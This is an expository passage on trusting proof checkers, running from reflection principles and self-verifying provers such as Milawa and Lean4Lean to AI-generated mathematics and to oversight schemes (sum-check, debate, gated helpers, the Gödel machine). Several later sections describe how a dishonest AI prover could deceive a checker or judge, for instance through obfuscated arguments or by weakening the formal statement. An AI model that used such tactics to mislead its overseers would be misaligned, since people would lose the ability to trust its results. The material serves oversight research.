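Let φ be a formula, and let S′ be S plus the axiom "if p is the code of an S-proof of φ(n), then φ(n)" for every pair of numbers p and n. S already proves each of these axioms, because checking a particular p is a finite calculation. By Reflection, anyone who accepts S′ is committed to the general statement about all p and n, which is uniform reflection for φ. Since the added axioms are redundant, Invariance implies that anyone who accepts S is also committed to it.

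Łełyk and Nicolai show that the two assumptions imply nothing beyond uniform reflection and that, for a theory such as PA, neither assumption alone adds any new theorem. The conclusion comes from applying Reflection to S′, whose extra axioms nobody would have chosen for their own sake. A critic can reply that they accepted S under its original axioms, and that proving each case separately did not commit them to the general statement. PA has this gap between "each case has a proof" and "every case is true", so the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already think the gap should be closed.

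### Dean's case against it

Dean argues that some people have principled reasons for accepting a theory and nothing stronger. He calls a theory epistemically stable if the view that justifies it justifies no stronger theory. One of his examples is William Tait's account of finitism, on which the elementary methods that Hilbert allowed are exactly those of PRA. Another is Daniel Isaacson's thesis, which gives PA a comparable status in arithmetic. If Tait is right, finitism gives a finitist no grounds for accepting PRA's reflection principle. Colclough (2024) also treats the existence of epistemically stable theories as incompatible with the implicit commitment thesis.

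The finitist would have to accept all of PA, which Hilbert hoped to justify by simpler means. For any property and any particular n, there is a simple proof that if 0 has the property, and k + 1 has it whenever k does, then n has it. The proof applies the second assumption n times. PRA can show that such a proof exists for every n, so uniform reflection for every formula of arithmetic gives induction for every property that arithmetic can express. Dean also objects that reflection principles bring strong forms of transfinite induction, in PA's case up to ε0. It is far from obvious that everyone who accepts induction on the natural numbers is committed to that.

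Brauer replies that his version of the thesis does not apply to Tait's finitist, who has no description of PRA as a whole that they could recognise as the theory they accept. He concedes that Isaacson's thesis refutes the fully general version, and defends a weaker one that he thinks is enough for people like us. Nicolai and Piazza, in *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories*, try to reconcile the two sides. On their account, accepting a theory always commits a person to a fixed set of further principles, but whether it also commits them to reflection principles depends on why they accepted it.

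That seems to be where the disagreement lies. Someone who accepts PA because its axioms are true of the natural numbers has a reason that also supports its reflection principle. The case is weaker for someone who accepts PA as a convenient tool. Brauer considers the suggestion that relying on a theory presupposes its consistency, since an inconsistent theory would prove everything. He objects that this gives a practical reason rather than evidence for consistency, and that an inconsistent theory could still be perfectly reliable in use if its shortest contradiction were too long for anyone ever to write down.

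### Adopting a stronger successor

A designer can have good reason to replace the reservoir's controller, A1, with a successor that A1 cannot certify. Suppose A1 reasons in T and the successor reasons in T plus uniform reflection for T. A1 can read the successor's program and prove which axioms it uses, but it cannot prove that they are true, so under its own rule it must reject the successor. The designer can still argue that A1 relies on what T proves being true whenever it opens a valve because of a T-proof, and that the new axioms only state what A1 relies on. If T is sound, the successor is also sound, and stronger. But this argument assumes that T is sound. If T were a theory like F, A1 would prove some false statements, while its successor would be inconsistent and could prove any action good.

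The designer might prefer a program that adopts new axioms by itself, for instance by adding reflection for its current theory every night and following some fixed notation through the ordinals. The program would grow stronger every day, but its rule determines every axiom in advance, and another program could list them all. Together these axioms form a single formal system, which does not prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. By choosing the rule, the designer has accepted this whole system on the first day, without a proof of its consistency from the system itself or from T.

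Going beyond the rule requires a new judgement that some further notation describes an ordinal. Turing attributed such judgements to intuition, by which he meant spontaneous judgements that are often, but not always, correct. He did not think any formal system could make them unnecessary. He wanted a logic that shows clearly where each one occurs, relies on intuition as little as possible, and leaves no reasonable doubt that its results are correct whenever those judgements are.

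## Proof checkers that approve their own replacements

A designer who wants a successor with stronger axioms has to accept those axioms without a proof. But often the successor is only meant to work faster from the same axioms, and a program can approve some of these successors by itself. The theorem prover Milawa, which Jared Davis built for his doctorate, starts with a very simple proof checker and replaces it ten times. Each time, the current checker first checks a proof about the new one.

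Davis (2009) observes in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* that proofs of a program's correctness are too long and dull for mathematicians to review, so people find and check them with software. This software is complicated and may itself contain mistakes. The usual remedy is to have a small kernel check every proof in full, down to the simplest logical steps, but this can be slow. Davis wanted to show in advance that a large, fast prover did not need those full proofs.

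### Milawa's eleven levels

Milawa's kernel is 1,700 lines of Lisp code. The first 800 lines are the Level 1 checker, and the rest handles commands to define a function, record a theorem or switch to a new checker. Level 1 accepts only primitive steps, such as cut, which derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not-A or C".

Level 2 adds 26 rules for rearranging formulas. One turns "A or B" into "B or A" in one step instead of two, and another replaces 126 primitive steps. Level 3 adds rules about equality and other basic functions. Levels 4 to 7 are mostly for splitting a goal into cases, and Levels 8 to 10 add rewriting, which simplifies a formula by applying equations that the user has already proved. At Level 11, a single step can apply a series of these techniques. A typical Level 11 proof records which techniques to apply, and the checker confirms it by applying them again.

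Davis measured two lemmas from his project at every level. Sizes are in millions of conses, the ordered pairs that Lisp uses to build its data.

| Level | First lemma: size | Seconds to check | Second lemma: size | Seconds to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,681 | 11,440 | out of memory | – |
| 2 | 441 | 2,968 | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 4 | 62 | 433 | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 6 | 38 | 342 | 426 | 2,737 |
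| 8 | 76 | 50 | 171 | 1,430 |
| 11 | 0.8 | 12.6 | 27 | 163 |

The first proof shrinks by a factor of about 4,600 between Levels 1 and 11. The second shrinks by a factor of about 300 between Levels 2 and 11. The computer ran out of its 32 gigabytes of memory before completing the Level 1 version of the second proof.

Davis used the full prover, which nobody yet had reason to trust, to find the proofs about the new checkers. He then had the software translate each proof into a form that the level below could check, so a mistake in the search could only produce a proof that the lower level would reject. The step to Level 2 worried him most, because Level 1 had to check it without any shortcuts. That step took 4,188 theorems, with 1.7 gigabytes of proofs, out of 13,563 theorems and 8.4 gigabytes in the complete series.

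### What the kernel requires before a switch

Before the kernel installs a new checker, the user must prove what Davis calls its fidelity:

For every x, if the new checker accepts x as a proof, then Level 1 accepts some proof with the same conclusion.

The current checker checks the proof of this claim, but the claim always refers back to Level 1. For each new rule, Davis wrote a function that expands a step using that rule into primitive steps. Given a proof of "A or B", for instance, the function adds the line "not-A or A", which is always available, and applies cut to get "B or A". He proved that the function always outputs a valid Level 1 proof of the right formula. Level 2 never needs to run the function because, as Davis's supervisor, the computer scientist J Strother Moore, explains in *Milawa*, Davis proved that the full proof exists.

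Write Prov_1(φ) for "φ has a proof that Level 1 accepts", and Prov_new(φ) for the same statement about the new checker. Fidelity is then

Prov_new(φ) → Prov_1(φ).

The reflection principle for the new checker would be Prov_new(φ) → φ, and by Löb's theorem Milawa's logic could prove this only for sentences φ that it already proves. Fidelity compares two sets of formal proofs and does not mention the truth of φ, so it would hold even if some of Milawa's axioms were false. A false theorem derived from a false axiom at Level 2 would also have a Level 1 proof. The new checkers are therefore no stronger logically, since Levels 1 and 11 have the same theorems and differ in how long their proofs are.

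Löb's theorem does keep some harmless checkers out. Suppose a new checker accepted a Level 1 proof of Prov_1(φ) as a proof of φ. If the logic is sound, whatever it proves to be provable really is provable, so this checker would accept no new theorems. But its fidelity claim would include

Prov_1(Prov_1(φ)) → Prov_1(φ),

which is an instance of reflection, and a sound logic cannot prove it for every φ. The kernel would therefore never install this checker.

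The kernel does not need a proof that its logic is sound, but anyone who relies on the switch needs to believe something close to that. Suppose Level 2 accepts a proof of φ. The logic can reproduce that calculation and combine it with the fidelity claim to prove Prov_1(φ). But a Level 1 proof is guaranteed to exist only if the logic proves no false Σ1 sentences. For example, a kernel built on PA + ¬Con(PA), which proves that every sentence is provable, could prove the fidelity of a checker that accepts everything. It would install this checker and then accept 0 = 1, even though PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent. Davis therefore begins with an ordinary mathematical argument, meant for human readers, that Milawa's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth.

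Fidelity's weaker conclusion also explains how the later proofs can be so much shorter. If one theory proves another sound, it can turn any proof in the second theory into an only moderately longer proof of its own. Level 1 cannot do this with a Level 11 proof of φ, because checking the proof and applying fidelity proves only Prov_1(φ), from which the logic cannot in general derive φ.

### Certifying Milawa from a stronger logic

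The kernel's checks leave two questions open: whether Milawa's logic is sound, and whether the computer runs the kernel correctly. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, answer both in HOL4, the proof assistant that Fallenstein and Kumar used for their work on self-modifying systems. The proof has three parts:

1. Every theorem of Milawa's logic is true under its intended meaning. The hardest case was the induction rule, which covers ordinals up to ε0, as Gentzen's consistency proof does. It required a proof in HOL that these ordinals have no infinite descending sequence.
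2. The kernel accepts only theorems of that logic, whatever checkers the user installs. The fidelity claim is a theorem of a sound logic and is therefore true, so a new checker cannot let in anything that Level 1 would exclude.
3. Jitawa, a Lisp system that Davis and Myreen wrote to run Milawa, executes the kernel correctly. It consists of about 8,200 lines of machine code.

Together these show that Milawa, running on Jitawa, never prints a false statement as a theorem, though it may stop with an error message. Jitawa takes five days to work through all eleven levels, about eight times as long as a good ordinary Lisp system takes.

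HOL, the logic of HOL4, is stronger than Milawa's logic, as any theory that proves Milawa's logic sound must be. So accepting this proof means trusting both that stronger theory and the HOL4 program. Davis and Myreen add that their model of the processor could be wrong, that the operating system almost certainly has bugs, and that a mistake in their definitions could give the final theorem a meaning they didn't intend.

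### How HOL Light falls just short of certifying itself

A prover for HOL cannot be fully certified in HOL itself. John Harrison, who wrote the proof assistant HOL Light, tried to get as close as possible in *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006). He modelled HOL Light's kernel, which is about 400 lines of code, inside HOL Light, leaving out the part that handles definitions. He then showed that HOL can prove the consistency of HOL without its axiom of infinity, and that HOL with one additional axiom can prove the consistency of the whole of HOL.

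To show that the logic is consistent, Harrison interpreted each of its types as a set and checked that every theorem is true under this interpretation. HOL has a type with two truth values, a type of individuals, and, for any two types, a type of functions from one to the other. Without the axiom of infinity, there may be finitely many individuals, so every type can be a finite set. HOL can code these finite sets as natural numbers and define truth for the whole collection.

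The axiom of infinity makes the type of individuals infinite. The functions from individuals to truth values then form a larger infinite type, the functions from that type to truth values form a still larger one, and so on without end. HOL contains each of these types, but defining truth for the whole logic requires a single type large enough to hold them all, which HOL lacks. Harrison's additional axiom supplies this type, and Gödel's second theorem implies that some addition was necessary.

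The weaker result is still good evidence about the program. HOL and HOL without infinity differ in one axiom and use the same code for the rules of inference, so a mistake in that code would probably have made the proof fail for the weaker system too. Davis summarises the two results as showing that "something close to the actual implementation of HOL" is sound. HOL Light checked the proof itself, so a bug could in principle have made it accept a bad proof, but only if the bug affected this particular proof in a way that kept the bug from being detected.

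### Candle, MetaCoq and Lean4Lean

According to Davis and Myreen, Kumar and others were extending Harrison's work in 2015 to include definitions and produce a verified program. The result was Candle, a version of HOL Light that Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen, Kumar and Thomas Sewell described in 2022. They proved in HOL4 that every theorem Candle outputs follows by the rules of HOL, down to the machine code that runs. Like Milawa's fidelity, this result concerns what the program accepts and does not require HOL to be sound. Showing that the theorems are also true requires Kumar's earlier result that HOL is sound. That result assumes a model of set theory with an infinite set, which serves the same purpose as Harrison's additional axiom. HOL4 cannot prove this assumption because it uses essentially the same logic as Candle.

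Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq, is based on a different kind of logic, in which a proof is a program and checking the proof means checking the program's type. To decide whether two types match, the checker may have to run programs inside them. The MetaCoq project used Coq itself to verify a checker for most of this logic, leaving out some features such as Coq's module system. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues presented the checker in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020).

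They proved that whatever their checker accepts is correct by the written rules of Coq's logic, but even this limited claim rests on an unproved assumption. Every function in Coq must terminate, and their checker terminates only if the programs inside types eventually finish running. They therefore took as an axiom that every well-typed program in Coq's logic finishes, a property called strong normalisation. This axiom implies that Coq is consistent, because a proof of a contradiction would be a program that finished and produced a value of a type with no values. By Gödel's second theorem, Coq cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so it cannot prove strong normalisation for its whole logic either. Milawa avoids this problem because Level 1 only walks through a finite tree of steps, and it is easy to prove that such a walk ends.

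Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean (2024) is a checker for the proof assistant Lean, written in Lean. Carneiro set out to prove that it accepts only what Lean's written rules allow. He could not assume strong normalisation, because some well-typed terms in Lean's logic can be simplified for ever. The correctness claim therefore covers only the proofs that the checker accepts, and the checker may give up on others. The verification was incomplete in the 2024 paper and depended on properties of Lean's logic that Carneiro had not yet proved.

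Carneiro argued in a 2019 thesis that Lean's rules are themselves consistent if ZFC remains consistent when one adds any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. Lean has a hierarchy of universes, which are types whose members are types, and each inaccessible cardinal supplies a set large enough to interpret one more universe. A single proof in Lean uses only finitely many universes, so Lean can use higher universes to model any fixed part of the hierarchy below them, but it cannot model the whole hierarchy.

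All three projects separate the correctness of the program from the consistency of the logic. For Candle and Lean4Lean, proving the program correct does not require assuming anything that Gödel's theorem makes unprovable. MetaCoq does need such an assumption, to prove that its checker terminates.

### The bugs that occur in practice

Most of the errors that users have found in proof software are ordinary programming mistakes. Incompleteness doesn't cause them or prevent anyone from fixing them. ACL2, the widely used prover on which Davis modelled Milawa, has no small kernel, so a mistake almost anywhere in its reasoning code can let it "prove" something false. Davis lists about 40 such errors that its developers fixed in 17 releases between 1998 and 2009. Three involve linear arithmetic, and others involve arrays, the expansion of abbreviations, and the test that lets ACL2 skip a definition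 it has already accepted.

A small kernel reduces the amount of code that can cause such errors, but Coq's kernel is complicated. Sozeau and colleagues reported that developers had found an average of one critical bug a year. One was in a fast evaluator that the kernel used for long calculations. The evaluator numbered the basic cases of a data type with a single byte. If a type had too many cases, the evaluator confused some of them with others, which was enough to derive a contradiction.

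The HOL4 proof exposed two bugs in Milawa's kernel, even though Davis had deliberately kept it simple and many people had read the code carefully. The kernel's initial table of how many inputs each function takes was incomplete, and the kernel accepted definitions with malformed parameter lists. Davis and Myreen saw no way to derive a false statement from either bug, though the second could have caused unpredictable behavior on an ordinary Lisp system.

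Running the same checker on different machines protects against faults in the hardware and the programming language. Davis checked his proofs on four computers with several Lisp systems. Some runs crashed or ran out of memory, but none rejected a proof. Every run used the same kernel, however, so each would have repeated any mistake in the kernel's code.

A second checker, written by someone else from the rules of the logic, can catch such mistakes. A false theorem gets past both checkers only if the same proof relies on an error in each. The second checker needs neither stronger axioms than the first nor a proof that the axioms are sound, because checking a given proof is a finite calculation. HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL can check one another's proofs by exchanging records of the steps, although in 2015 this still worked poorly for very large proofs. Lean4Lean can recheck all of Lean's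 main mathematical library, taking 20 to 50 per cent longer than Lean's own kernel.

A second checker is much less useful if the mistake is in the rules that both programs implement. In 2013 Coq users found that its rule for deciding which recursive definitions terminate was too permissive. Combined with an axiom that treats equivalent statements as equal, which most mathematicians would consider harmless, the rule led to a contradiction. Any checker that applied the published rule faithfully would have accepted the proof of that contradiction. Milawa's two bugs appear in Davis's dissertation as well as in the code, so a programmer who wrote a second checker from that description might well have copied them. Davis and Myreen found them only when they compared the code with a separate definition of what Milawa's formulas mean.

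## A weak checker and a strong prover

Before Milawa switches to a new checker, someone has to prove a claim about every proof the new checker could accept. There is much less to prove if the old checker stays in place and examines each new proof as it arrives. The proofs can then come from anywhere, because the checker examines only their steps, not how they were found. A careless or dishonest prover can waste computing time, but it can't get an invalid step accepted.

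The prover may be far more capable than the checker, which certifies one theorem at a time. Gödel's and Löb's theorems don't limit how capable the prover can be, since nobody has to show that its output is always correct. Users still have to trust the checker's axioms and its code, since checker kernels have had bugs.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, offered formalizations of "many of the proofs" in Lean. A formalization is a theorem and its proof written in Lean's language, which Lean's kernel can check. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of results with a complete Lean proof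 at 42%. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain issues, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. The company revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying hypotheses, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the errors, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, credits outside experts.

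A kernel is good at catching a wrong sign, because a line with the wrong sign doesn't follow from the lines before it. Human readers are much slower. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who works with Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean proof. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first.

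Checking outputs also requires access to them. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until OpenAI releases it, outsiders who believe the result are trusting the prover, the company or the committee.

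### What a Lean proof is a proof of

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. It can't check whether that statement says what the manuscript's author meant, so someone has to compare it with the statement in the manuscript. Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems.

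Definitions need the same care. If a file defined "prime" to mean "odd", Lean would accept a very short proof of "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", because every such number is 1 plus an odd number. The proof would be valid, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open because it uses the usual definition of "prime".

The mismatches that reviewers have found are less blatant. One of OpenAI's manuscripts, on a "hyperbolic obstruction", requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape built from points, edges and triangles. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) points out that the Lean version omits this requirement, which OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation. Omitting an assumption makes a theorem cover more cases, but if the theorem is that a certain kind of object exists, omitting a requirement on that object weakens the theorem, because an object of the wrong kind could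 then satisfy it.

*Paper2Lean* (2026), which presents a system that translates research papers into Lean, gives an idea of how often mismatches occur. Four experts in mathematical optimization compared the system's output with the 20 source papers and judged 473 of 494 statements faithful. The other 21 also had complete Lean proofs, so the kernel had accepted them. A translator that has to produce a proof can make the task easier by adding an assumption that isn't in the paper.

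The kernel still saves a lot of work. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites research by Kallel and El Louadi on another release of AI-written results. In that release, the statements a person had to audit were a small fraction of the proofs the kernel had checked. A reader can skip a thousand pages of argument and concentrate on the theorem and the definitions it uses.

Software can do part of the audit too. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and later results can depend on the gap. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes *LeanTrail*, a tool that mechanically traces everything a theorem depends on and looks for such gaps. The tool uses a language model to compare meanings. Nobody has proved anything about that model's judgements, so this part of the audit again relies on an uncertified system.

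The prover may also write the statement it has to prove. According to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), OpenAI's model first produced the arguments for ten results that the company released in August. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalized the results afterward. OpenAI took responsibility for the proofs' correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It would be safer for someone else to set the formal statement before the prover starts, so that the prover can't make its own task easier.

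### Two proofs of Navier–Stokes

Even when the formal theorem is the right one, the Lean proof may not follow the manuscript's argument. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. The written proof, which constructs a flow that breaks down in finite time, came with a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and finds that they differ.

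One difference is in a lemma that bounds the solution of a simpler equation. To bound the solution's derivatives up to order m, the manuscript uses derivatives of the given function up to order m + 4, while the corresponding Lean theorem uses derivatives up to order m + 5. Because it requires one more derivative, the Lean theorem is weaker and doesn't confirm the lemma as written. The manuscript and the Lean proof also sum different infinite series to get their bounds. For a pressure term, the Lean bound contains a quantity that the manuscript's bound doesn't, and the two proofs use different arguments.

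Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

A chatbot can turn a bad argument into a valid Lean proof, as a small experiment by Bastounis and colleagues shows. They gave a chatbot a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write that proof in Lean. The false proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the expression is 1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true and Lean accepted it, but that acceptance is no evidence for the argument the chatbot was given.

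The mismatch does no harm if people only want to know whether the theorem is true. It matters more to mathematicians who want to reuse a lemma from the manuscript, because the version they cite may have no formal proof.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in arbitrary mathematical text is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program stops). If they are right, no program can translate every text faithfully. This worst-case result doesn't prevent a mathematician from confirming that one particular formal statement is the right one, which is all that most users of a Lean proof need.

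### The sum-check protocol

Lean's kernel reads a finished proof in full, but for some claims that proof would be far too long to read. A checker can handle more of these claims if it can send the prover randomly chosen questions. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced the standard method, the sum-check protocol, in 1990.

Take the polynomial g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3, with all arithmetic modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. The prover claims that the values of g at the four points where x and y are 0 or 1 add up to 16. This is true, since the values are 3, 3, 4 and 6. The checker could add these up itself, but the protocol also works for sums that are much too long for that.

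1. The prover sends a polynomial in one variable, 4X + 6. It should equal g(X, 0) + g(X, 1), the sum over y with x left open.
2. The checker adds its values at 0 and 1. They are 6 and 10, which make 16, as claimed.
3. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 5, and computes 4·5 + 6 = 26. The prover now has to justify a smaller claim, that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 26.
4. The prover sends 10Y + 8, which should equal g(5, Y). Its values at 0 and 1 are 8 and 18, which make 26.
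5. The checker picks another random number, say 7, and computes 10·7 + 8 = 78.
6. The checker works out g(5, 7) for itself. It is 70 + 5 + 3 = 78, so the checker accepts.

Only the last step uses g directly, and it needs only a single value.

Now suppose a dishonest prover claims that the sum is 17. Sending 4X + 6 would expose the lie at once, so it has to send something else:

| Step | True claim, 16 | False claim, 17 |
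|---|---|---|
| First polynomial | 4X + 6 | 5X + 6 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 6 + 10 = 16 | 6 + 11 = 17 |
| Value at X = 5 | 26 | 31 |
| Second polynomial | 10Y + 8 | 15Y + 8 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 8 + 18 = 26 | 8 + 23 = 31 |
| Value at Y = 7 | 78 | 113, which is 16 modulo 97 |
| g(5, 7) | 78, accept | 78, reject |

The false claim fails only the last test, and an unlucky checker would have accepted it. The checker accepts only polynomials of the form aX + b, and two different ones agree at no more than one of the 97 possible values of X. For 5X + 6 and 4X + 6, that value is 0. If the checker had picked 0 in the first round, both polynomials would have given 6, and the prover could have answered truthfully from then on. The second round gives the prover another such chance, so the checker accepts a false claim with probability at most 2 in 97, about 2%. Repeating the check five times with fresh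 random numbers lowers the probability that a false claim passes every time to less than one in 200 million.

The order of the steps matters. If the prover knew in advance that the checker would pick 5, it could send 47X + 82. The values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 17 modulo 97, and its value at 5 is 26, the true value. The prover could then finish honestly, and the checker would accept the false sum. So the checker's numbers must be unpredictable, and the prover must send each polynomial before seeing the next number. The check requires no assumptions about how the prover works or what it is trying to achieve.

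With 100 variables instead of two, the full sum has about 10^30 terms. The protocol takes 100 rounds and one evaluation of g. If each variable appears only to the first power and arithmetic is modulo the prime 2^61 − 1, the checker accepts a false claim with probability below one in 10^16.

### IP = PSPACE

Many questions can be written as sums of this kind. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "a and b" becomes ab and "not a" becomes 1 − a, so any formula built from true-or-false variables becomes a polynomial. Adding up its values over all choices of 0 and 1 for the variables counts the ways to make the formula true. A prover can use sum-check to show that this count is 0, meaning that no choice makes the formula true. The obvious written proof goes through every choice, and there may be no short one.

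Adi Shamir extended the method in 1990 to formulas in which "for every" and "there exists" alternate. "For every" becomes a product of two values, and "there exists" has a similar translation. Repeated products would make the polynomials too large for the checker to read, so Shamir rewrote the formulas to keep them small. The result is the theorem

IP = PSPACE.

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer using memory bounded by a fixed power of the question's length, with no limit on time. IP is the class of questions that a checker can settle by questioning a prover, in time bounded by a fixed power of that length. When the answer is yes, some prover always convinces the checker. When the answer is no, no prover can convince it with probability above one third, and repetition makes that probability as small as desired. The two classes are equal, so the checker can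 verify answers that it probably could not find on its own.

The theorem is about computing resources and gives the checker no extra logical strength. Each question it covers is a finite calculation that PA could settle in principle. For example, a checker could become confident through interaction that ZF has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than a million symbols. The theorem covers this claim because a program can test it by going through every string under that length, reusing the same memory. But Con(ZF) is about proofs of every length, and no finite series of such interactions would establish it.

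The prover may need to do an enormous amount of work. In the ZF example, known methods would require something close to an exhaustive search. The theorem guarantees that a powerful enough prover could convince the checker, but this helps only if someone can build that prover.

### Debate

Most questions people want to ask an AI system have no formal statement. Whether a plan for running a reservoir is wise depends on forecasts, costs and the needs of the people downstream, and no kernel can check that. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for such questions. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides which system won.

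Debate comes from the same branch of mathematics. Suppose the proponent claims that for every pattern of rainfall there is a valve setting that prevents an overflow. The opponent names a pattern, the proponent names a setting, and the judge simulates that one case. If the claim is true, the proponent has a good reply to any pattern. If it is false, the opponent can name a pattern for which no setting works. The debater with the right answer can therefore always win. With more rounds, debate can handle claims with more alternations of "for every" and "there exists". Irving and colleagues showed that a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE by debate, without using random numbers. With one prover and no random numbers, the judge could settle only questions for which a yes answer has a short written proof.

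Unlike sum-check, which catches a lone dishonest prover, debate needs an opponent able to find the right reply. If the opponent misses the dangerous rainfall pattern, the judge accepts the false claim. The guarantee holds only if both debaters play as well as possible and the judge is right about the last small question. For AI systems, training would have to produce debaters that play this well, and the theorem doesn't cover training.

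In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a further difficulty called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater presents an argument with many steps, at least one of them wrong, and neither side can find the mistake, even if the honest debater knows the conclusion is false. This can't happen in the theorem, where the debaters have unlimited computing power and would find the mistake, but it can happen with real systems, whose computing power is limited.

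In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a way around this. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then challenges one of the estimates, and the debate continues with that smaller claim. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, which it can do without finding the mistake.

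Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that must all be right. If the estimator gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance. The prover can raise that figure only by showing that some particular step deserves a higher estimate. Hiding a mistake where nobody finds it is therefore no longer enough for a dishonest prover to win.

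An honest prover with a long and correct argument could lose for the same reason. The 2025 result therefore assumes that the honest prover has a stable argument, meaning that its conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. Under assumptions of this kind, the honest prover can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. Several independent measurements of a dam's strength might support a stable argument. A long mathematical proof is usually not stable, because one wrong sign can invalidate it, as happened in OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts. For such proofs, a kernel that checks every line is the better tool. It is still unclear how many of the questions that matter in practice have stable arguments.

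### Moves chosen with stronger axioms

A checker may also receive a proof from axioms it doesn't share. If a controller that reasons in PA gets a ZF-proof from its helper, it can confirm that ZF proves the theorem, but it can't in general conclude that the theorem is true.

Lean proofs have the same limitation, because Lean's logic is far stronger than PA. Someone who accepts only PA learns from a Lean proof that Lean's rules yield the theorem. If the proof uses only elementary steps, someone could rewrite it for PA, but the kernel's approval doesn't show whether this is possible.

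The controller can still make use of a helper with stronger axioms if it limits what the helper can do. Let the helper work as follows:

1. Find the next ZF-proof.
2. If it proves Good(b) for some move b, and b is on an approved list, make that move.
3. Go back to line 1.

PA proves that this program never makes a move that is off the list. Only line 2 moves anything, and only after comparing b with the list. The proof would be the same if ZF were inconsistent. The helper could then "prove" every move good, but the program would still make only moves on the list. No general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do, but this one is easy to analyse because its designer made every move pass through one test.

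PA proves only that b is on the list. The claim that b meets the goal depends on ZF's proof of Good(b), and PA gives no grounds for trusting that proof. All the safety therefore has to come from the list, and a good list can be hard to draw up because moves that are safe separately may not be safe together. For example, closing one outlet may be harmless while closing all of them causes a flood.

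A better test would check the move itself against the state of the reservoir, instead of only demanding a T-proof. It could allow a move only if a calculation shows that the water will stay below the limit until the next move, and that at least one allowed move will then be available. If the starting state is safe and the description of the reservoir is accurate, the controller can prove by induction that the reservoir never overflows, whatever the helper does.

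Some safe plans will fail such a test because the calculation is too crude to show that they are safe, and the helper can't use its stronger axioms to get them approved. It can use ZF only to choose among moves that the controller has already shown to be safe. The controller's proof also assumes that the helper has no other way to reach the valves and can't alter the list or the test. If the helper may rewrite its own code, the test has to cover those changes too.

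## Self-modifying programs that must pass a gate

If a controller's helper can rewrite its own code, the controller needs a way to decide which rewrites to allow. A gate is a procedure that must stop and either accept or reject each proposed change. It can fail by accepting a change that makes the program worse or rejecting one that would improve it.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. It may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change raises its expected utility, a number that measures how well it can expect to do from then on. It has four parts:

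- A problem solver acts on the surroundings, for instance by setting a reservoir's valves.
- A utility function assigns a value to each possible future.
- A set of axioms describes the hardware, the initial code, the utility function and whatever the designer knows about the surroundings.
- A proof searcher runs alongside the problem solver and derives theorems from the axioms.

The searcher looks for a theorem stating that switching to some new code now has higher expected utility than letting the present code continue. The present code would keep searching and might find a better change later, so the comparison already accounts for the option of waiting. When the searcher finds such a theorem, the machine switches. The new code may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

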